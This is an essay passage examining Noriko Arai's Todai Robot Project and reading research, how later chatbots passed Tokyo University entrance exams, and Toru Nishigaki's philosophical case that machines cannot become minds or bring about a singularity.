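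One question gives pupils a textbook sentence about major-league baseball and asks them to pick the matching chart. The sentence says that 28% of players come from outside the United States and that about 35% of these are from the Dominican Republic. Dominicans are therefore about 9.8% of all players (35% of 28%), which the correct chart shows as a thin slice. Only 12% of middle-school pupils and 28% of high-school pupils chose it. Many others, including some of above-average ability, picked a chart that labels the Dominicans 35.4% and the Americans 28%. Arai called this reading by keyword search. The comparison with her robot is convincing here, because these pupils matched the numbers to the names and ignored the words that connected them.

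Another item asks whether two sentences about 1639 mean the same thing. In the first, the shogunate expels the Portuguese and orders the feudal lords to guard the coast. In the second, the Portuguese are expelled and the lords order the shogunate to guard it. Of 857 middle-school pupils, 57% correctly answered that the meanings differed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Arai and Ozaki rejected the suspicion that pupils weren't trying. On an easy question about where the world's religions have spread, only 1% of the high-school pupils chose Hinduism, which the passage does not mention. Careless guessers would have chosen it much more often.

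The group results don't fully fit Arai's conclusion. She and Ozaki wrote that pupils did worse, and guessed more, on the questions that were hard for AI. But in both years shown above, more pupils were at guessing level on "same meaning or different" than on matching a picture. Success rates are also hard to compare between a question with two possible answers and one that asks for every correct picture out of four. And people may do worse on inference than on grammar because inference is harder, not because they read like machines.

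Some items also measure vocabulary. In one, pupils read that "Alex" is a nickname for both the female name Alexandra and the male name Alexander, and then had to give Alexandra's nickname. Of the middle-schoolers, 38% answered "Alex" and 39% answered "female". The Benesse magazine reported a suspicion that more and more pupils don't know the word for nickname (愛称). If so, their problem is not knowing a word, which is less serious than being unable to follow a sentence.

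Arai's slides also report correlations of about 0.81 to 0.88 between a high school's average reading ability and the deviation score needed to get in. She suspected that reading ability largely decides which high school a pupil can enter. That may be true, but scores were lower where more families received help with school costs, so poverty could be harming both reading and exam results. Correlations between school averages are also usually stronger than those between individual pupils.

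### Arai's forecast for jobs

In a 2015 interview, Arai guessed that machines might replace about 30% of white-collar jobs. She said the near future would look different depending on whether the robot's deviation score passed 55 or came close to 60. The score was above 57 in both 2015 and 2016.

Arai did not expect work to run out. She thought demand would hold up for jobs that need judgement and an understanding of other people, including care work and running a business, and for odd-job workers, whose customers can ask for anything. But workers who read by matching keywords would compete with machines that did it faster, and would struggle to learn a new trade from written instructions. Her scenario for 2030 therefore combined a labour shortage with rising unemployment and insecure work, followed by wider inequality and weaker domestic demand. Matsuda had also worried about retraining,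 but because he thought people would have too little time for it.

Her remedy was to ensure that everyone could read a middle-school textbook by the end of middle school, which she considered more important than teaching programming or English. She and Ozaki suggested taking about half the time Japanese lessons spend on guessing the writer's feelings and using it for logical work, such as reading graphs and checking sources.

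### The machines pass

AI systems began to overcome the language barrier before chatbots arrived. In 2019 researchers at the telecoms company NTT, who had worked on the robot's English, reported that a newer system had scored 185 out of 200 on the written English section of that year's Center Test.

The Tokyo company LifePrompt then tried general-purpose chatbots on Todai's exam, with teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marking the written answers. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports that OpenAI's model failed in 2024 and its successor o1 passed in 2025, four years after the Todai Robot Project's target date. In 2026 ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 in the sciences, against 453 for the best human applicant, and 452 in the humanities, against 434. It also beat the top applicants to law and medicine at Kyoto University. According to Asia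 News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026), its mark in mathematics for science applicants rose from 38 to 120 out of 120 in a year.

Scores on the nationwide multiple-choice test also rose. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the subjects Todai's law-track applicants usually take. LifePrompt had blocked its access to search engines. ChatGPT scored lowest in Japanese, at 90%, compared with 48% for Arai's robot on its mock test.

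ChatGPT's weak spot on the Todai exam was the world history essay, where it scored 25%. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, which summarises a report in the newspaper Nikkei, says ChatGPT had the knowledge but connected it poorly. It also lost marks for writing too much. This sounds like Arai's description of a machine that pastes facts together. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 80% in world history in the same trial, so the weakness was specific to ChatGPT, not a limit of the method.

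To address the possibility that the models had already seen the answers, a separate trial by Nagase, which runs the Toshin cram schools, gave three models the written papers as soon as each session ended on the two exam days in February 2026. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) (Latest AI Passes Todai's Medical-Track Level and Nears 90%) reports that all three scored above 80% in both the sciences and the humanities, against a usual pass mark of around 60%. They had trouble reading diagrams, and Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, worked out the formulas for a figure but failed to draw it. In Japanese history, the models tended to summarise the source documents when asked for historical analysis.

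### What is left of the argument about meaning

Arai's prediction about the exam was wrong, and so was her reason for it. Nagase's models succeeded on questions they had never seen, which Arai expected a statistical machine to be unable to do. Engineers reached a top score without first discovering a mathematics of meaning. Language models use linear algebra, calculus and probability, all of which were available to Arai in 2017. The improvement over her robot came from a better network design, more data and far more computing power.

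Arai could still say that the models pass without understanding. She believed that many pupils did the same, and she and Ozaki had written that an exam's format mattered less than whether it asked questions nobody could answer without grasping the meaning. But they had also given examples of such questions, and today's chatbots easily answer the one about summer nights. Either the chatbots understand it or the question never required understanding. If Arai takes the second option, she can keep her claim about meaning, but it can no longer be used to predict which tasks a machine will fail at. It then gives no reason to rule out a singularity, which Matsuda defined by what computers can do.

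Japanese specialists still disagree about how to describe the new systems. Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, compared the 2026 results to a calculator beating people at sums and said humans were still better at creating new value. Sadao Kurohashi, who directs Arai's institute, said in a spring 2025 interview that systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini had very recently begun to show "real cleverness", which he distinguished from the calculating power of a supercomputer.

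Arai does not appear to have replied in print to the exam results. Her recent books are about how well people read. *シン読解力* (roughly, True Reading Ability) is a sequel to her 2018 bestseller and draws on data from 500,000 people. The National Diet Library dates it to February 2025. A companion workbook from the same month has questions about whether readers stumble over words such as "several" and "various", or copy text into a notebook one character at a time.

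Arai's findings about pupils do not depend on what machines can do, because a child who can't follow a textbook is in trouble either way. But in 2017 she and Ozaki also promised that people who could read, listen and write well had nothing to fear from AI, because AI could not really use language. That promise is much harder to defend now, and reading lessons may no longer protect the jobs she hoped they would.

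## Nishigaki: why he held that a machine cannot become a mind

Arai had argued from mathematics that computers process symbols without grasping their meaning. Toru Nishigaki reached the same conclusion from biology. He had worked on computers himself. In *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, an interview from about 2017 for Japan's science funding agency, JST, he recalled designing a mathematical model of a mainframe operating system and studying at Stanford in 1980, when expert systems were in fashion. He then joined Japan's fifth-generation computer project until the work damaged his health. He thought AI had failed in Japan mostly because its engineers ignored the philosophy behind it.

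Nishigaki's philosophy began with the question of what information is. In *基礎情報学の射程* (The Range of Fundamental Informatics), he asked how a reader can finish a thick book and say it held little information. The book has plenty of symbols, but few of them matter to the reader. He held that information in the basic sense exists only for living things, to which something can matter. He applied this theory to AI in *ビッグデータと人工知能* (2016), subtitled "Discerning the Possibilities and the Traps", and worked out its philosophical side in *AI原論* (2018).

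### Rules and the rules that change them

*Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron* (2019), Yamamoto's review of the later book, reports that Nishigaki called machines open, heteronomous systems and living things closed, autonomous ones. A machine is heteronomous because its operating rules come from outside, and open because an outsider can examine them. A living thing changes its own rules as it adapts to its surroundings. Nishigaki called the way it changes them the meta-rule. The meta-rule changes too, and no outsider can observe or predict how. A child who keeps failing at a puzzle may try another method, and after enough failures may also change how she looks for methods.

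A neural network also changes its rules during training. Its rules are a long list of numbers *w*, the strengths of its connections. The training program repeatedly replaces *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* measures the network's errors, ∇*L* points in the direction that increases *L* fastest, and *η* sets the step size. But engineers chose the formula, so by Nishigaki's definition the network is still heteronomous. In *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, a short statement in English (*kokoro* means heart or mind), he allowed that some programs are complex and opaque enough to be "pseudo-autonomous".

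He took the idea of a closed system from autopoiesis, a theory that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. It holds that a living system continually produces itself. A cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, while a car factory makes cars. Kawashima (2016), in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, classed the AI of the third boom with the factory because it has to produce outputs for purposes that people set. *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* (Between the Likeness and Unlikeness of Humans and Machines), a Keiso Shobo book chapter that draws on Nishigaki's work, lists several human abilities, of which autopoiesis is the only one that no machine has. Refrigerators, for example, regulate themselves, spam filters learn, and computers copy their own data.

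An autopoietic system also builds its world from within. In the JST interview, Nishigaki said that dogs, cats and even insects watch the world with their own eyes. He thought brain science describes only one aspect of a mind, even though a scientist who studies a brain from outside may conclude that it produces the mind. He believed AI researchers missed this limit because they were naive realists, who assume that a single objective world exists and that we simply take part in it.

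This is a good reason not to conclude that a machine has experiences just because it behaves as if it did, but a weaker reason to think that living things are unpredictable. I can predict that a cat will come when I open a tin, even if I never know what the world is like for the cat.

### Can anyone read a trained network?

Keita Nishiyama (2023), in *人工知能がもたらす新しい世界像* (The New World-Picture that AI Brings), stressed that deep learning does more than follow its designers' rules or replay what it has stored. AlphaGo, the program that beat a master of the board game Go, had found winning patterns in old games rather than memorising them.

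According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki accepted that following a machine's changing rules may be hard in practice, but said it remains possible in principle. Nishigaki was right in the sense that engineers can copy every number in a network, give it the same input and random seed, and repeat the calculation exactly, which nobody can do with a person. But someone can read all the numbers without understanding what the network will do next. Satoshi Kurihara, the AI researcher who compared the 2026 exam results to a calculator, made the same point about ordinary software in *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* (2021) (What Lies behind Fears of AI, and Living with It). He wrote that no engineer now understands all the code of an operating system, the kind of program on which Nishigaki started his career. As a practical answer, Kurihara proposed having AI monitor AI.

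If "in principle" covers a network with a trillion connections, it is hard to see why it shouldn't cover a brain, which is also a physical object. Nishigaki would have to answer that anyone who treats a mind as a physical object seen from outside is already a naive realist. Nishiyama took the opposite view, that humans, other living things and AI probably share one underlying mechanism. Testing a neural network won't settle their disagreement, which is about what an outside description of a living thing leaves out.

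### The cat and the yellowtail

In 2012 Google researchers trained a network on unlabelled images from YouTube, and part of it came to respond strongly to cats. Enthusiasts took this to mean that AI had begun to learn human concepts by itself. Nishigaki replied that the network had sorted images by their patterns, in a way that happened to match how humans sort them.

His counterexample was yellowtail, which supermarkets sell as *hamachi* if it was farmed and *buri* if it was wild. The concepts depend on where the fish grew up, so a network can't learn them from appearance alone.

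That is a fair criticism of the claims about Google's network. But shoppers often can't tell the two apart by eye either, and rely on the label. A language model trained on text about fish farms, fishing boats and menus can learn how people use both words. Nishigaki could still say that only a creature that eats, shops and has something at stake can have a concept, but then his claim, like Arai's about meaning, no longer predicts what a machine will get wrong.

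### Does the singularity thesis contradict itself?

Nishigaki thought AI researchers were confused about their goal. Some wanted to imitate human intelligence, which helps a living body survive, while others wanted absolute knowledge, true for everyone everywhere. He accused Kurzweil of trying to reach absolute knowledge by imitation, since Kurzweil expected superhuman machines to come from reverse-engineering brains and uploading minds. Human brains are imperfect, so a faithful copy would be imperfect too.

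The objection works against anyone who promises absolute knowledge, but a singularity requires only a machine far better than people. The Keiso Shobo chapter quotes a comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said a neuron peaks at about 200 cycles a second and a recent processor runs at about two billion. A computer would need many cycles to imitate one neuron, so its advantage would be much smaller than those figures suggest. Even so, a copied brain that ran only a thousand times faster than the original would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Engineers could also run many copies and have them check each other's work, as scientists already do even though their brains are equally imperfect.

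He also considered a network of many specialised AIs that exchange information through the cloud and together amount to a general one. Yamamoto reports that Nishigaki thought such a network might come closest to strong AI. But he denied that it would escape the problem, because people describe and specify how it works, and nothing guarantees that it would surpass human intelligence or reach absolute truth.

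The lack of a guarantee does not make something impossible. And people who specify every part of a network may still not know what the whole will do. Kurihara gave the example of a flash crash, a sudden plunge in share prices. If many trading programs sell heavily when prices fall fast, and a few also sell when they detect a burst of posts about terrorism, those few can push prices down and cause the rest to sell. Such a crash shows that a network can do things its makers did not plan even when every program in it follows its instructions, though it is hardly a sign of superior intelligence.

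### Past data and the wholly new

Nishigaki drew on the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux for his argument about novelty. Most philosophers since Kant have held that we can know the world only in relation to us. Meillassoux, in his speculative realism, argues that we can speak of the world as it is without us, but that its facts are contingent, so even the laws of nature could have been different. Nishigaki asked whether speculative realism could give AI research the foundation it lacked, and decided that it could not do so alone. He regarded even scientific statements about the world before life as hypotheses, stories that most scientists currently believe, and his own account of living things would presumably have the same status.

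Nishigaki kept Meillassoux's distinction between two kinds of possibility. In the first, the possible outcomes exist in advance and chance picks one, as when someone rolls a die. In the second, something wholly new appears that was not among the existing possibilities, as when life first arose on Earth. Nishigaki argued that a machine is limited to the first kind because it answers from a probability model of past data. A living thing exists in time that never repeats, and has to survive in situations it has never met.

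An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a hard case for this argument. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment of values satisfies every constraint, a computer can find it quickly by trying each value for one variable and following the links. Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture is about puzzles with no such assignment. It states that for any small *ε* > 0 and a large enough *k*, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − *ε* of the constraints from those in which none satisfies more than *ε*. (NP-hard means that no fast method exists unless P = NP, which almost no specialist expects.) The conjecture also has consequences for other problems, such as splitting a network in two so as to cut as many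 links as possible. A known fast algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the best result, and if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. So a program trained on past data had produced an idea that specialists had not found.

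Nishigaki could answer that every possible proof is a finite string of symbols, so this one was already on the list of possible strings. But that would be equally true of a proof by Moshkovitz. If choosing from the list is enough to prove the conjecture, neither people nor machines need any other kind of novelty to do mathematics at the highest level. Kurihara came close to this position in a later article, *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* (Social Change Brought by the Coexistence of People and AI), where he wrote that AI cannot create ideas from nothing but may one day make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

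Mathematics has fixed rules, though, and Nishigaki was thinking of animals that have to cope with a changing world. His example in the *kokoro* statement was automated driving, which he said could not yet handle sudden changes in its environment. Driving is a better test of his claim than a mathematical proof. But the words "as of today" in that passage suggest that engineers might fix this fault, while his theory requires a limit they could never remove.

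### Surpassing people without being alive

A machine may not need to be alive or conscious to surpass people. The future that the philosopher Yasuo Deguchi describes in *人とAIのあるべき関係* (The Proper Relationship between People and AI) does not depend on machines being alive. He calls AI a functional entity that is coming to surpass humans intellectually and is entering every field of inquiry, including the humanities. He fears mass unemployment in intellectual work and what he calls "human unemployment", in which people lose the self-esteem that came with being the most intelligent beings on Earth.

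A machine also doesn't need Nishigaki's kind of autonomy to act independently. Kurihara defined an autonomous system as one that has goals, tries different ways of reaching them and acquires new behaviour. By that definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is merely automatic, an insect is nearly automatic, and a future AI could be fully autonomous. Nishigaki held that the insect is autonomous and the AI never will be. Both definitions are reasonable, but Kurihara's is more useful for predicting what a machine will do.

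### The monotheism thesis

Nishigaki also traced the singularity idea to Judeo-Christian monotheism. According to Yamamoto, he identified three elements: a creator God made the universe according to a plan of salvation; the plan is written in *logos*, or reason, so correct reasoning leads to the truth; and a chosen few can interpret it. Nishigaki emphasized the doctrine of the Trinity, which the Council of Nicaea adopted in 325, because it allowed the human and the divine to meet in one person. He followed this history through the Enlightenment's belief in progress to a modern cult of money, shaped by the Calvinist idea that success is a sign of salvation. In his view, the singularity was becoming a new mystical story for the many people whom this economy leaves poor.

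Both stories do have a coming transformation, a promise of immortality and a few people who understand the change in advance. The history may help explain why audiences like the idea, but it doesn't determine whether engineers will succeed in building a superhuman machine.

As part of this argument, Nishigaki noted that a great many outstanding computer scientists, including Kurzweil and Google's founders, are of Jewish descent, and pointed to Jewish influence in the field. This is the worst part of his case. We can't infer what people believe from their ancestry, let alone whether their beliefs are true. Joseph Weizenbaum, one of the best-known critics of AI, was a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany. The argument doesn't fit Nishigaki's own historical account either, since Judaism rejects the Trinity and Kurzweil grew up in a Unitarian church, a tradition named for rejecting it. Whatever Nishigaki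 intended, listing prominent Jews as evidence of Jewish influence is also common in antisemitic writing.

Japan is also a problem for the thesis. The Keiso Shobo chapter contrasts the Western fear of trespassing on God's work with a Japanese tradition that has no divine creator of humanity and finds spirits in many things, including technology. It concludes that people in both traditions have wanted to make artificial life, and mentions the popularity of the robot boy Astro Boy and Sony's robot dog AIBO. Matsuda, who wanted an AI with the "Japanese spirit", also believed in the singularity.

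### An oracle with no one to blame

Nishigaki worried mainly that the people who run the machines would pass AI off as a thinking subject and persuade the public to accept its output as a divine oracle. He called this a skilful form of religious rule for the 21st century.

His account of autonomy explains how the operators might then escape blame. On one common view, people are responsible for an act if they could have chosen otherwise. A program following an algorithm has no such choice, so nobody can reasonably hold it responsible. But someone who loses money on an investment may say that the AI recommended it, and may not even have known that the adviser was an AI. As human and machine decisions become entangled, nobody can tell whose judgement led to the harm. Nishigaki expected some operators to find this convenient, and warned that AI could serve as a cover for racial discrimination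 when companies use it to sort and label people.

This argument has held up much better than his case against the singularity, and doesn't depend on that case. The more accurate a machine is, the more persuasive it becomes as an oracle, and patients who have seen it outperform their doctors will be less inclined to question it. *AIの「意識」論争は何を隠しているか* (What the Debate over AI "Consciousness" Hides), a 2026 opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, similarly warns that treating AI as conscious could help companies avoid responsibility for harmful products. Lawmakers can deal with much of this without a theory of life, because courts already hold manufacturers liable for defective goods, and that liability doesn't depend on whether a product has free will.

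### Amplifying human intelligence

Nishigaki wanted intelligence amplification rather than a machine that replaces human judgement. Matsuda had treated amplification as a stage on the way to the singularity, but for Nishigaki it was the goal.

Kurihara gave the example of TEZUKA2020, a project in which a team used AI to help create a new comic in the style of Osamu Tezuka, the late author of *Astro Boy*. The program generated plots, and the developers expected the writers to choose the most coherent ones. The writers found those dull and preferred the program's odd combination of a philosopher, an actor, Greece and the Tokyo district of Hibiya, which they eventually developed into a story with a homeless hero. Kurihara also saw a risk that someone who works for years with a biased AI might gradually start to think in a biased way without noticing.

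Nishigaki returned to the subject after the arrival of chatbots with *AI人類学* (AI Anthropology), subtitled "Super-Ethics in the Age of Generative AI" and published in May 2026, five months before the Unique Games proof. Its first part, "Doubts about Generative AI", begins with a chapter on large language models and the singularity hypothesis. Kodansha, his publisher, presents the book as a "third way" between simply approving of AI and simply rejecting it, which is close to the position he had reached in 2018.
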